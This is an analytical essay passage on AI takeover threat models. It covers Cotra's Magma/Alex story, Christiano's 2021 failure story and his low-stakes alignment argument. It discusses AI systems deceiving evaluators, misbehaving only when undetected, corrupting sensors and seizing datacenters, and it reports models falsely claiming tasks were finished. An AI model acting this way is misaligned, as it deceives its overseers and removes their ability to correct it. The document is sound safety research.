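Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, tells a more detailed story about one model. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research and development using an ordinary computer. Cotra assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on many different tasks with human feedback is enough to produce a model that can automate science, and that Magma works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She explores what would happen if companies were this careless, without claiming that they will be.

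Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate people working at computers. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning, using scores from human evaluators and automatic checks. Alex comes to understand its own training very well, including the psychology of the people who score it.

Cotra then adds that the scores are sometimes wrong, a point missing from Christiano's tie. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably score higher by keeping this quiet. Modern evaluators surely have mistaken beliefs too, along with biases that a clever model could exploit. A model that is always honest loses points in these cases, while a model that lies only when lying raises its score does not. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game." More thoughtful evaluators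 would help, but they would mostly change which lies raise the score. In her view, honesty could at best tie with playing the training game, and only if the training contained no case in which Alex could see that dishonesty would raise its score.

Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay consider an objection close to Christiano's reassurance about gradual modification. Adults punish children for stealing while the children are still bad at it, and most children grow up unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. Alex might likewise learn to dislike tricks while it was too weak to get away with them. Cotra replies that a dislike of tricks is only one of many attitudes Alex could pick up early, and that it would have to survive a long period in which tricks were well rewarded. Cotra adds that Alex, unlike a young child, has already read a great deal when reinforcement learning begins,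 probably including papers on reinforcement learning.

The reply about reading weakens Christiano's reassurance, which relied on systems learning to behave before they were sophisticated enough to scheme. But Alex has presumably also read a lot about honesty and what people want from their assistants. If so, it also starts reinforcement learning with a better grasp of the intended goal, and it isn't obvious which kind of knowledge would have more effect.

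### What Alex goes on learning after deployment

In the lab, Alex has no direct access to the internet, and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research in the real world, and it continues to train Alex on how well they perform. Cotra says explicitly that training continues after deployment, when Alex begins to affect the world outside the lab and to train on that experience.

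She writes that humans and automatic checks could keep scoring the copies' work in this phase. Magma could also use outcomes as feedback, such as the efficiency of the chips the copies design, the performance of the models they train, whether experiments confirm their hypotheses, and how much money they make for Magma each day.

This feedback gets cruder as the copies of Alex get further ahead of Magma's researchers. The researchers become like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on whether people seem better off and whether profits are going up. These are the proxies of Part I, but Alex's overseers very quickly have nothing better to use.

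Cotra separated the lab from deployment to keep the story simple, but she expected companies to train large models continuously over many years, with no real separation between deploying one model and training the next. She thought that by the time AI could transform the world, most of its further training would be "learning from doing."

In Cotra's story, however, Alex already plays the training game when it leaves the lab. Later training makes it better at research and keeps giving it rewards to pursue. Eventually, the copies of Alex are powerful enough to get more reward by taking over than by pleasing humans. They could seize the datacenter and edit the record of their rewards, force people to enter high scores, or control everything the evaluators see. If Alex wants something other than reward, it would probably still be better off without humans in charge. Cotra emphasizes that a takeover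 would not mean Alex had generalized badly in the usual sense, because it would be applying the skills it had learned to the same task in a new setting.

### Do penalties teach honesty or patience?

Suppose Magma catches a copy of Alex getting around Magma's security measures. The obvious response is to give this behavior a large negative reward, penalize similar behavior found in old records, and create test situations where Alex could do it again. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the bad behavior that Magma can detect. But she thinks it would also favor a model that misbehaves only when nobody will be able to punish it.

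A simple calculation, which is not in Cotra's essay, shows why. Let *g* be the reward that Alex gains from some forbidden action, *p* the probability that Magma finds out, and *L* the penalty if it does. The action changes Alex's expected reward by *g* − *pL*. An honest model never takes the action, so its expected reward doesn't change. A reckless model always takes it, and does badly if Magma is good at catching it. A patient model takes the action only when *g* is greater than *pL*, so if it estimates the odds correctly, it never does worse than the honest model in expectation. Raising the penalty makes the patient model misbehave less often. But no finite penalty deters it when *p* is close enough to zero, and after a successful takeover, nobody at Magma could impose one.

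Magma might also correct old rewards whenever it learns more about what Alex did. According to the *Appendices*, this would teach Alex to care about the reward that remains on record after all the corrections. Tricks that fool an evaluator only briefly would then earn Alex little. But a model trained this way has also learned to look further ahead, and a takeover would let it make the last correction itself.

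Fake opportunities to misbehave would make Alex more careful, because it could not always tell them from real ones, but they have a similar limitation. A model that does original research will learn things no human knows. If Alex finds a security flaw that it could recognize only because of its own discoveries about computer hardware, it can be fairly sure that Magma did not plant the flaw as a test.

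Steven Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a negative reward for lying and stealing looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught. Byrnes expects the system to end up motivated to avoid getting caught.

Christiano is less sure. In his talk, he imagined a system that breaks a server and receives a low reward for it. The system might learn not to do such things, or it might learn to make sure that no human ever goes back and flags them. He said it was "very unclear" which behavior gradient descent would produce. There is some reason to expect the first, because "leave the security system alone" is a simple rule that does as well as patience whenever Magma would catch the culprit. A patient model has to understand the audits, give up easy gains and estimate its chances of detection.

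Cotra thinks it would be dangerous to rely on gradient descent to favor the nicer policy when another policy scores higher. She would probably change her mind if researchers made many correct predictions, in different domains, that a model would depart from the highest-scoring behavior. For example, they might reward a model that can recognize red for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Cotra expects most people to agree that such results would be very hard to produce. These experiments would test whether researchers can predict such departures in general, but they would not directly show whether penalties make models honest or patient.

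Alex Mallen, who had worked on these questions at Redwood Research, counts Christiano and Cotra among those whose threat models recent events have vindicated (*Alex Mallen's Shortform*, 2026). Mallen's reason is that developers now optimize heavily for outcomes, which has reinforced a lot of competent misbehavior. Mallen thinks the resulting motives lie somewhere between deliberate reward-seeking and a jumble of proxies, and that if current models care about something like their score at all, they do so without relying much on a detailed understanding of how their training works.

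This supports Cotra's point about faulty scores better than it supports her prediction of patience, because a patient model needs to understand who checks its rewards and when. It also gives only limited support to Part II, whose influence-seekers do well in training in order to gain power later. Mallen stresses that AI can be dangerous without doing this. More recent experiments measure reward-seeking directly.

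### Does it matter whether training ever stops?

In 2020, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked, *Do mesa-optimizer risk arguments rely on the train-test paradigm?* A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the goal its training rewards. The most worrying kind behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal. The reader wondered whether such a system would still be much of a threat if training continued throughout deployment.

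Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper that introduced the term, replied that online learning would make little difference. At any time step *t*, a system that learns online is in the same position as one that trained on steps 1 to *t* − 1 and was then deployed for step *t*. So online learning does no more to prevent a wrong goal than the same number of steps of ordinary training. The main difference is that online learning is more dangerous, because ordinary training usually happens in a sandbox. Developers can still correct a system after it does something terrible, but that doesn't help if the damage is irreversible. The formal argument that retraining can repair bad behavior therefore relies on the assumption that a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm.

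The reader agreed about the wrong goal but thought that online learning might still make betrayal less likely. If a system's next mistake will immediately change its weights, it faces a quicker and more obvious threat than if the only risk is a human switching it off. Hubinger agreed that online learning might make it harder for a deceptive system to defect, though it would not change the probability of a wrong goal. He was not convinced that this would be good, because an early defection that people can recover from gives them a warning. In Cotra's story, penalties remove such warnings in much the same way.

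Hubinger's comparison counts training steps without considering what the system is trained to do in them. A thousand steps of laboratory exercises and a thousand steps of selling things to customers could push a system's goals in different directions. So the argument shows that continued training is no special protection against initial misalignment, but not whether deployment feedback causes drift. According to another answer in the same discussion, lifelong learning might weaken the part of a system that pursues its own goal, or that part might steer the system into situations that strengthen it.

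Donald Hobson, another contributor, suggested that a system under continual training should produce whatever the training rewards until it gets a chance to edit its own code, and then delete the part that updates it. On this view, continued training keeps the system doing what is rewarded but also gives it a strong reason to end the training.

A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raised the same question, asking how continual learning would affect that model's distinction between training and deployment. The reply was that one would have to pick a time in deployment and ask which motives would have influence then. So the selection argument still applies under continued training, but its answer may differ from one point in deployment to another.

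### If the systems stopped learning

In the freezing test, where systems stop learning at release, an influence-seeker that already understands its position can still make itself useful, take on more work and wait for a crisis. The automated auditors have also stopped learning. People could therefore still lose control if the systems were useful enough at release for people to rely on them for most important work.

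That condition was hard to meet in Part I, where people gave up influence to systems that kept improving. It is easier to meet here, because Part II assumes that training produces systems that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behavior to achieve specific goals. So the answer to the freezing test is yes on the ordinary reading of Part II. It could be no if influence-seeking first arises from trial and error across the economy, since freezing would stop that process before it produced any influence-seekers.

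The answer for Alex is more clearly yes. Cotra assumes that by the end of its lab training, Alex is capable enough that many copies could defeat all of humanity. Frozen copies could still design better chips and earn money for Magma to spend on running more copies, although Magma could not release an improved Alex.

Freezing might remove one of Alex's possible motives for taking over, though. The *Appendices* point out that Alex will probably continue to receive rewards in deployment, which makes it fairly clear what maximizing reward would mean there. If Magma stopped giving rewards when it stopped training, an Alex that cared only about reward might gain nothing by taking over, although an Alex with other ambitions would still have reason to do so.

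### If they began with the right goals

Part II is harder to assess if the systems start with the intended goals. People would still give more work and higher scores to systems that seem nice. If the scores were always accurate, influence-seeking would give a well-behaved system no advantage. Real scores contain mistakes, so the updates could eventually turn good systems into influence-seekers, much as they spoiled the grocery's pricing system. But Christiano's reassurance is also strongest in this case, because every update would modify a system that already had the intended goals.

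Christiano doesn't settle which effect would be stronger, so the answer to the aligned-start test is "possibly." The loss of control he describes doesn't depend on that answer, because initial misalignment would suffice if the influence-seekers are capable and people trust them with enough responsibility.

Cotra comes closer to an answer by considering an Alex that develops a benevolent goal in the lab, such as empowering humans. Its scores would constantly push it to give up that goal, or at least to stop acting on it straightforwardly. If Alex kept the goal anyway, it would probably have done so by learning to deceive its evaluators as skillfully as any other model would. This argument is about the lab, but Magma continues to reward Alex after deployment, and Magma's judgments only get worse. A benevolent Alex would therefore face the same pressure in use. If its goals drifted under that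 pressure, it could end up taking over. Cotra thinks the main way things could work out for Magma is for Alex to keep its benevolent goal.

Cotra does not say how quickly the pressure would work. In her simplified story, the copies of Alex produce decades' worth of innovation in months, and a benevolent Alex could use the first of those months to tell Magma that its scores reward deception. In the slower world she actually expected, people would have more time to listen to such a warning, but years of bad feedback could also change the system giving the warning.

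## Christiano's 2021 story: systems retrained after each discovered failure

In Cotra's story, one company penalizes one model for the misbehavior it catches. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), published a year earlier, describes a whole society that does this diligently for years and still loses control. Part I doesn't specify what does the learning, but in this story people explicitly retrain their systems on failures they discover after deployment.

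In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He also assumed that the systems' goals are natural extensions of what their training rewarded, which is why the title mentions outer alignment. He considered this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story.

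### From judging designs to judging results

AI systems start running factories, warehouses and building sites, and soon they design the factories and the robots too. Other AI systems finance the construction, using forecasts and audits that also come from AI. For a while, this still makes sense to people, and many of them get rich. The US defense establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, and its top priority is for the US boom to keep pace with China's.

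Then the work becomes too complicated for people to evaluate. Engineers can't tell why one robot design is better than another, or how a factory has traded robustness against cost, so developers can no longer train systems to produce designs that look good to engineers. Instead, they train on results they can observe, such as whether customers like the products, whether account balances go up, and whether American cities survive in war games.

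This goes wrong in a few places. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, on the condition that the enemy corrupts the communications so that everything there seems fine.

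People fix these problems fairly easily. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser gets a large negative reward. If someone corrects an audit, developers train on the corrected figures and add a penalty. Satellites also check on the city. The systems learn to treat early figures only as evidence about how things will look later, and to make sure nothing looks suspicious next year. People also audit the auditors, and put up a hundred cameras in case someone tampers with one.

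Meanwhile, automated factories come to make mostly parts for other automated factories, and chief executives can discuss their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. At some point, drones can steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner. New regulations and extensive surveillance solve this by making sure somebody always has to answer for the damage. In effect, the harm done by drones becomes part of the reward function of every AI system in the world. Hardly anyone understands how the regulations work, but people can tell they are effective because nobody is dying.

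People also train watchdog systems to warn them of danger. At first, the warnings explain real problems, and people act on them. Later, nobody can tell a real warning from an invented one. Some auditors always find nothing wrong, and others, trained to be more skeptical, always find a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would understand.

By the end of the story, machines have built most of the sensors and the communication lines between them. People would have foreseen and prevented any catastrophe visible on camera, so the one that happens does not appear in the reports. Machines plant security flaws in some sensors and destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize datacenters, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

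The systems attack the sensors because they choose actions by how good the sensor record will look to people. Christiano had in mind something like the "unaligned benchmark," a design he described in 2018. It predicts what its sensors will record after each possible course of action, estimates how highly people would rate that record, and searches for the course with the highest rating. What a camera can show is far less constrained than what the world can be like, so a sufficiently powerful search will find it easier to fake a record of a wonderful world than to create that world.

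### Three months or twelve

An example with made-up numbers shows the effect of the penalties. Suppose the financial adviser has three possible plans. Investing honestly scores 5. A crude fraud scores 9, but the client discovers it in month 4, and the penalty for a discovered fraud is 50. A more careful fraud scores 8, and nobody ever discovers it. The developer settles the final score at the end of an audit window, based on what people know by then.

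| Plan | Score with a 3-month window | Score with a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Honest investing | 5 | 5 |
| Fraud discovered in month 4 | 9 | 9 − 50 = −41 |
| Fraud never discovered | 8 | 8 |

With a 3-month window, the crude fraud wins, because the developer has recorded the score before the client complains. Honest investing comes third, behind the careful fraud. After the scandal, the developer extends the window to 12 months. Now the careful fraud wins, honest investing comes second, and the crude fraud does terribly. Extending the window to ten years wouldn't help, because the careful fraud is never discovered.

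In both cases, the adviser chooses the plan that looks best at the end of the window. If its goal is to look good in hindsight, the developer has left that goal unchanged and changed only which plan achieves it.

The penalty does produce honesty if the adviser can't think of the careful fraud, since 5 is better than −41. This is presumably why retraining works so well in the early years of Christiano's story. As with Alex's forbidden actions, the choice also depends on the odds of discovery. If the careful fraud had more than a 6 percent chance of being discovered, honest investing would be the better plan. Better sensors raise that chance, but more capable systems find plans that lower it again. Once AI systems also design the sensors, people have little influence over the sensors or the plans.

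An anonymous commenter on the story was more optimistic about such repairs. In the commenter's example, an AI system designs a car and leaves out some of its structure because no crash test requires it. People then die in crashes they would have survived in a more conservative design. Engineers could add a term to the score and have a new design ready for prototyping the same week, much faster than a human organization could. The example is a good case for retraining, but it relies on people noticing fatal crashes. Christiano had told the same commenter that reports about outcomes were the kind of understanding that scared him, since trying to reduce near misses "may just transform them into full-blown catastrophes."

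As in Cotra's story, people would also have trouble telling whether the penalties had made the adviser honest or only careful.

### Every machine is misaligned

Andrew Critch, whose own story about automated companies (the Production Web) had reminded Christiano to publish this one, asked in the comments whether each machine was misaligned or only the ecosystem as a whole. Christiano replied that "every single machine in the story is misaligned." Each machine looks for and finds a plan whose outcome people will judge to be good in hindsight. No machine cares about giving people what they want, so they don't get it. Christiano explicitly ruled out the interpretation that some machines were trying to help but their interactions prevented it.

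Critch asked for more detail, and Christiano listed actions that the machines could easily tell were contrary to what their operators wanted:

- The adviser and the factory understand that customers will be unhappy when they find out some months later, and go ahead anyway.
- The watchdogs frighten or comfort people, depending on what people asked for, and none of them honestly explains what is going on.
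- The machines that build and defend the sensor networks leave openings for attackers who will help keep up appearances.
- At the end, machines seize cameras and datacenters, although people only ever cared about the recordings as a sign that they were safe and happy.

An aligned watchdog, by contrast, would explain to people how the sensors were likely to become corrupted and advise them on how to prevent it.

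A fraud might involve many AI systems, but Christiano thought it still made sense to look for the problem in individual ones. For example, a system that prepares financial statements considers many possible statements and selects one that will deflect an auditor's attention, even though it can predict that its user would object.

Christiano attributed the machines' misalignment to a training method that was unlikely to produce aligned systems. Companies deployed the systems because they were often useful anyway, and kept them because nobody knew of another method that was similarly useful. He added that one could just as well blame other things, such as the failure to make deals that would have avoided the outcome. On his account, deployment feedback failed to fix the misalignment but did not cause it, since none of these explanations involves a system that had good goals and lost them in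 use.

### Is a longer horizon a new goal?

It is less clear whether the machines' goals stayed the same. The adviser used to ignore anything that happened after month 3, and now it takes month 12 into account. One could say that it has become better at pursuing the same goal, or that its goal has changed.

Some of Christiano's wording supports the first reading. He describes models that "keep trying" to make things look good according to some kind of augmented human judgment, and that come to treat early figures as a signal about the real goal. On this reading, the first adviser already wanted to look good in hindsight but misjudged what people would find out.

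Christiano's reply to Critch supports the second. If the first adviser understood that its client would be unhappy in month 4, it wasn't misjudging anything. An adviser that wanted to look good in hindsight would have changed its plan if someone had truthfully told it, before any retraining, that the client would discover the fraud. Christiano's adviser already knew this and went ahead. Retraining therefore made it care about something it had previously ignored, which counts as drift under the definition used here.

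The first reading could still hold if the adviser only ever wanted a high score and knew that the developer settled scores after three months. It would then have changed its plan when the developer changed the window, as a taxpayer might when the tax rules change. But the goal Christiano gave the adviser concerns how things look to people, not the score itself. He treats an adviser that cares about the score as a variation on the story.

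The second reading seems better for the earliest systems, but this drift is unusual. The developers wanted it, and the adviser did not stop caring about its client, because it never had. The drift also affects only the first generation or so. Later in the story, nobody deploys sloppily trained systems anymore, so new systems already have long horizons when they are deployed.

Still, the longer horizon is important to the ending, because a system that cares only about the next three months has no reason to help corrupt a sensor network over several years. When people penalize the Ponzi scheme, they remove a small fraud but also give the system a reason to plan further ahead. In its work on fitness-seekers, Redwood Research makes the related point that a system that cares only about the return on a single action might be less likely to take over than one that cares about the reward for a whole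 task, although the two usually behave the same way.

Retraining could also improve the goal. In an example that Christiano gave Filan later in 2021, an AI system running a warehouse fakes its delivery data, and the incident goes into the training data as something very bad. Like the system that broke a server, it could learn either to do its job or to keep such incidents from being recorded. Christiano thought the second lesson was, in a natural sense, the right one by the training algorithm's standard. If the system learned the first, retraining would have improved its goals. The 2021 story assumes without argument that this doesn't happen.

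### Do current models try to look good?

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) cites Christiano's story and describes behavior resembling its early stages. It is mostly about its author's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long and difficult tasks. The models often claimed to have finished when they hadn't, and left out the parts of a task that were hardest to check. On very difficult tasks, they fairly often cheated without making this clear. The author calls this behavior "apparent-success-seeking."

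Having a second copy of the model review the work only partly helped. Some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the model had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the system doing the work had run its own reviews along the way. The author guessed that optimizing against one review process had made another somewhat less reliable, which is a problem for a society that hopes to stay safe by auditing its auditors.

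According to the essay, companies will probably also train on real usage, partly to fix these problems. A system could then learn from whether anyone noticed its tricks, even much later. It could come to pursue apparent success more broadly and over longer periods, which might eventually lead to a takeover.

But the behavior described in the essay is much less coherent than in Christiano's story. The author thinks it comes mostly from a mix of habits that did well in training, and saw no clearly intentional lies. The author gave a 70 percent chance that these particular problems would greatly diminish within a year, although similar ones would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check. The essay is decent evidence that training can reward looking successful, but little evidence that current models plan months ahead to avoid discovery.

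### Applying the two tests

In the freezing test, the adviser keeps recommending Ponzi schemes, and clients keep finding out in month 4. Some people lose a lot of money, but they can see what is happening and take their business elsewhere. Nothing trains the systems to take the next year into account. The boom also stalls early, while people still understand the economy well enough to run it. The answer to the test is therefore no, because people don't lose control.

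Christiano said that the systems could involve "almost no learning" and still run into similar problems, because the basic story doesn't depend much on how far they rely on planning. As in Part I, the story could therefore still happen with systems that were already extremely capable at release, provided that they also cared about looking good next year.

In the aligned-start test, the adviser starts with its client's goals, and the developer scores it by the same rule. It invests honestly and scores 5, although careful fraud would have scored 8. Training can only reinforce plans that the adviser tries, so the higher score for fraud has no effect while every copy is honest. Pressure toward fraud starts once a copy happens to try a profitable deception, or once a competitor's adviser reports better returns.

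Even then, aligned systems would have a better chance here than in Part I, because this society penalizes every fraud it hears about and honest systems would report many more. The watchdogs are the weak point, because once people can't tell real warnings from invented ones, they can't reward honesty. Feedback could then gradually train an honest watchdog to say whatever people respond to. The answer to the aligned-start test is therefore "possibly, but late." Honest systems would have had years to warn people before that point, and Christiano plainly thought such warnings would be very valuable.

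As Christiano tells it, the story needs both a bad start and later learning. It resembles the version of the grocery example in which the pricing system pursued only profit from the first day but had to learn how to make it.

### Christiano's variations

In one variation, each system's objective is its own training score, or more precisely the data going into the copy of itself in training. Such a system only has to take over the machinery it runs on, rather than seize every sensor at once.

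In another variation, the systems have some unrelated goal, as the influence-seekers of Part II do. If people can't take back the resources these systems control, the systems don't need to corrupt any sensors. Christiano told Filan that systems with such arbitrary goals were "radically more speculative" than systems whose goal is their own training signal.

In both variations, control usually fails somewhat earlier than in the main story. Christiano thought they offered more opportunities for technical solutions, but that building more sensors would help much less. A system whose goal is to make the cameras show good things has to deal with every new camera, while a system with a different goal can ignore most of them.

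Christiano guessed that the transition from a somewhat weird world to explosive growth would take between 3 and 30 years. It takes about three years in the main story, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less scary because people would have more time to solve the problems.

Christiano was also skeptical that society would be so competent. In a messier version, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft, people yell at each other, and the process for correcting mistakes breaks down early. Retraining would then matter less, because people would discover many failures but not manage to penalize the systems for them.

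### Why don't the machines expose each other?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in the comments why the AI systems all seemed to be on the same team. Christiano replied that they weren't, and that they constantly competed in ordinary ways, such as marketing hamburgers for rival chains. But many of them would do well in a world where people were deluded, so they would tend to create one, whether or not they explicitly coordinated. Each system benefits when its own record looks good, so one faked set of records can benefit nearly all of them.

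Another commenter asked why a security system couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot against the cameras. Christiano answered that the plot would have to not look clearly bad to people even after someone had pointed out all its hidden problems. It might depend on interactions between computer systems that no human can follow. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. This is also the easiest part of the story to doubt, because a single accuser with a demonstration that people could understand might be enough to stop the plot.

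Kokotajlo also found it odd that the story contained war games but no wars, since wars have been common and rapid technological change might tempt countries to take risks. Christiano was mostly extrapolating from the previous seventy years without a major war, and thought one might well come before the events of the story. Kokotajlo thought society's competence was the least plausible part of the story. He also expected some groups to build systems that weren't even superficially aligned, for example by making an AI curious and hoping for the best. Christiano imagined such systems existed in the story too, but thought they would supply only a minority of the competitive pressure.

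Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, thought other failures would probably come first. He asked why people in the story didn't go collectively insane from AI-powered propaganda. Such propaganda would also affect the feedback signal, because manipulated people would be judging what looks good in hindsight. Christiano replied that the AI in the story is still aligned enough to protect people from most of it. Automated systems would read messages before their recipients did, and senders might have to put down deposits or accept legal liability. Recognizing a manipulative message should take about as much sophistication as writing one, so a defender with equally good AI could keep up.

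Dai then described a harder case, in which someone's AI seems to be having a normal conversation about morality but is trying to convert the other person. Christiano suggested that after several such messages, a defender would notice that the errors all pushed in the same direction. Dai worried that filters like this would themselves start to shape moral progress. If someone honestly changed their mind in an unexpected direction, their own AI might warn them that saying so could get them blocked. Christiano hoped that people would put off the hardest moral questions until after the dangerous period, but was less sure that they would. He thought the general problem of manipulation might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though it didn't seem particularly hard in principle.

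Dai also asked why safety researchers in the story didn't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers criticize each other's proposals. Christiano replied that they did, and that developers had trained the story's systems with such methods or better ones, but he assumed that these efforts weren't enough. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would be that difficult, but a reader who expects AI-assisted research to go well has little reason to accept the ending. Christiano thought that an international agreement to stop, perhaps with AI negotiators helping to broker it, might be the easiest way to avoid this failure.

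## What retraining can and cannot repair: the low-stakes argument

The society in Christiano's 2021 story retrains its systems after every failure it discovers, and loses control anyway. His *Low stakes alignment*, published the same year, describes conditions under which this kind of ongoing training is a real safeguard. If people can score decisions correctly, and no small number of decisions matters much, they can let a system make mistakes and train the mistakes away, so it doesn't have to behave well in every new situation. Neither condition holds in the story, where the scores reward frauds that nobody discovers and the machines eventually seize the sensors.

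### The setting

A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that no AI systems anywhere can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If some systems try, continued retraining changes their behavior before anything irreversible happens.

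Suppose a bakery chain uses an AI system to decide how many loaves each shop gets every morning. A bad order wastes bread or leaves a shelf empty, but no single order ruins the chain. Christiano's formal definition uses these quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions, which here means orders.
- *U*[*t*](*y*) is the expected utility if the system's decision number *t* is *y* and an aligned system makes every decision after that. It includes later effects of the order, such as a regular customer who finds an empty shelf and never comes back.
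- *ρ* is the largest difference that any single decision can make to this utility.
- *k* is the delay before retraining. Developers can train on everything up to decision *t* before the system has to make decision *t* + *k*.

The goal is for the system's utility to fall short of what an aligned system would have achieved by at most a constant times *ρk*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision allowed by this bound shrinks as decisions accumulate. The product *ρk* is the damage that systems can do before retraining corrects them, and Christiano notes that the bound is only meaningful if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake.

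Rohin Shah liked that the low-stakes assumption is about the world and not the AI system. One could instead assume that the system is trying to earn the true reward, but Christiano found it unclear what that would mean in a new situation where there are several reasonable ways to extend the reward.

### Adding up the losses

Christiano first assumes that developers have a perfect objective, meaning they can compute *U* exactly. Suppose the bakery would finish the year with a utility of 100 if an aligned system placed every order. The first order is bad, so the bakery would finish with 99 even if an aligned system placed all the later ones. The second order is as good as an aligned system's, so the figure stays at 99. The third lowers it by half a point, to 98.5. The total shortfall of 1.5 is the sum of the individual losses. No loss counts twice, because *U* is calculated for each decision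 on the assumption that an aligned system makes all the later ones.

This turns a long history into a series of separately scored decisions, the kind of problem online learning theory studies. A learner makes a decision, observes the loss, adjusts, and moves on to the next. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule.

The √*T* bound is a theorem for convex losses. A convex loss is roughly bowl-shaped, so a learner moving downhill cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Online gradient descent adjusts the learner after each decision in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and its regret is of order √*T*. According to the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), no method improves on that order in the worst case. For example, if a fresh coin toss determines the right answer each time, no learner can expect to be right more than half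 the time. But after *T* tosses, either heads or tails will typically be ahead by an amount of order √*T*, and a fixed rule that always picked that side will have beaten the learner by about that much.

With *ρ* = 1, *k* = 100 and the constant set to 1, the bound on total loss after 1 million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the bound is ten times larger, at 100 × 10,000 = 1 million, but the bound per decision has fallen to 0.01.

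Christiano's formula also overstates the loss from delay. For convex losses and a constant delay, a learner can keep its regret to order √(*kT*). One way is to assign the decisions in turn to *k* separate learners, so that each gets feedback on one decision before making its next. Each learner makes *T*/*k* decisions and loses about √(*T*/*k*), so together they lose about √(*kT*). In the example, this reduces the loss per decision after a million decisions from 0.1 to 0.01.

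### What about neural networks?

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Christiano acknowledged this but expected something similar to hold. He reasoned that if gradient descent fails to find the best weights, this should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so he compared the system with the best model that training could find. He also argued that any satisfactory alignment method must in any case explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. A commenter wondered whether Christiano's comparison sets the standard too low. If people would otherwise have done the work themselves, the relevant comparison is with those people, who might do better than any model that training can find.

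In 2021, all the experiments Christiano knew of were broadly consistent with his expectation, and he was prepared to change his mind if new ones were not. One reason to doubt it is that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of each, then repeated the sequence. After each round, they copied the model and measured how efficiently the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

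The smallest models, with 5 and 12 million weights, began to get worse at this right after the first round. A model with 83 million weights began to get worse only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. Every model eventually declined, including the largest, with 314 million weights, and the delay grew less than proportionally with model size. Commercial language models are far larger, and developers can always start again with a fresh network. But the √*T* argument depends on a system learning from its hundred-millionth decision about as readily as from its first, and these results suggest that developers can't assume it will.

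However, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) compares gradual and abrupt task changes on four benchmarks and finds that networks kept their ability to learn for longer when the change was gradual. Retraining might therefore work better in a slow transition than standard experiments with sudden changes suggest.

### A measure that is slightly wrong

The perfect objective is the least realistic part of the argument. Suppose the bakery's shops count unsold loaves every evening, but nobody counts the customers who leave without bread. The system will learn to send slightly too few loaves, and more evenings of the same data will not correct this.

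The following example extends Christiano's argument and is not part of it. Suppose the order that scores best on the proxy is worse for the bakery than the order it wants by *ε* = 0.02, on the same scale as before. Retraining brings the system closer to the best-scoring order, so the loss per decision from learning shrinks, but the loss from the proxy stays at 0.02 per decision and adds up to *εT* over *T* decisions.

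| Decisions | Loss from learning, *ρk*√*T* | Per decision | Loss from the proxy, *εT* | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 25 million | 500,000 | 0.02 | 500,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 0.02 |

Early on, most of the loss occurs because the system is still learning, and anyone watching would see it improve. The loss from the faulty proxy equals the loss from learning at 25 million decisions and is twice as large at 100 million. With the tighter bound for delayed feedback, the two would be equal at only 250,000 decisions, so better learning makes the proxy the main problem sooner.

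*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. In a footnote, it suggests a similar bound of order *ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*, where *ε*′ is the share of cases in which the agent still makes mistakes after it has learned its training task well.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that learns over *K* rounds from *M* sources, such as human raters, each of which says whether the system's behavior was better than a reference. Each source's preferences can depart from those of an ideal judge by a total of at most *ω*. The paper gives an algorithm with regret of order √(*K*/*M*) + *ω*, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proves that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on *ω* in the worst case.

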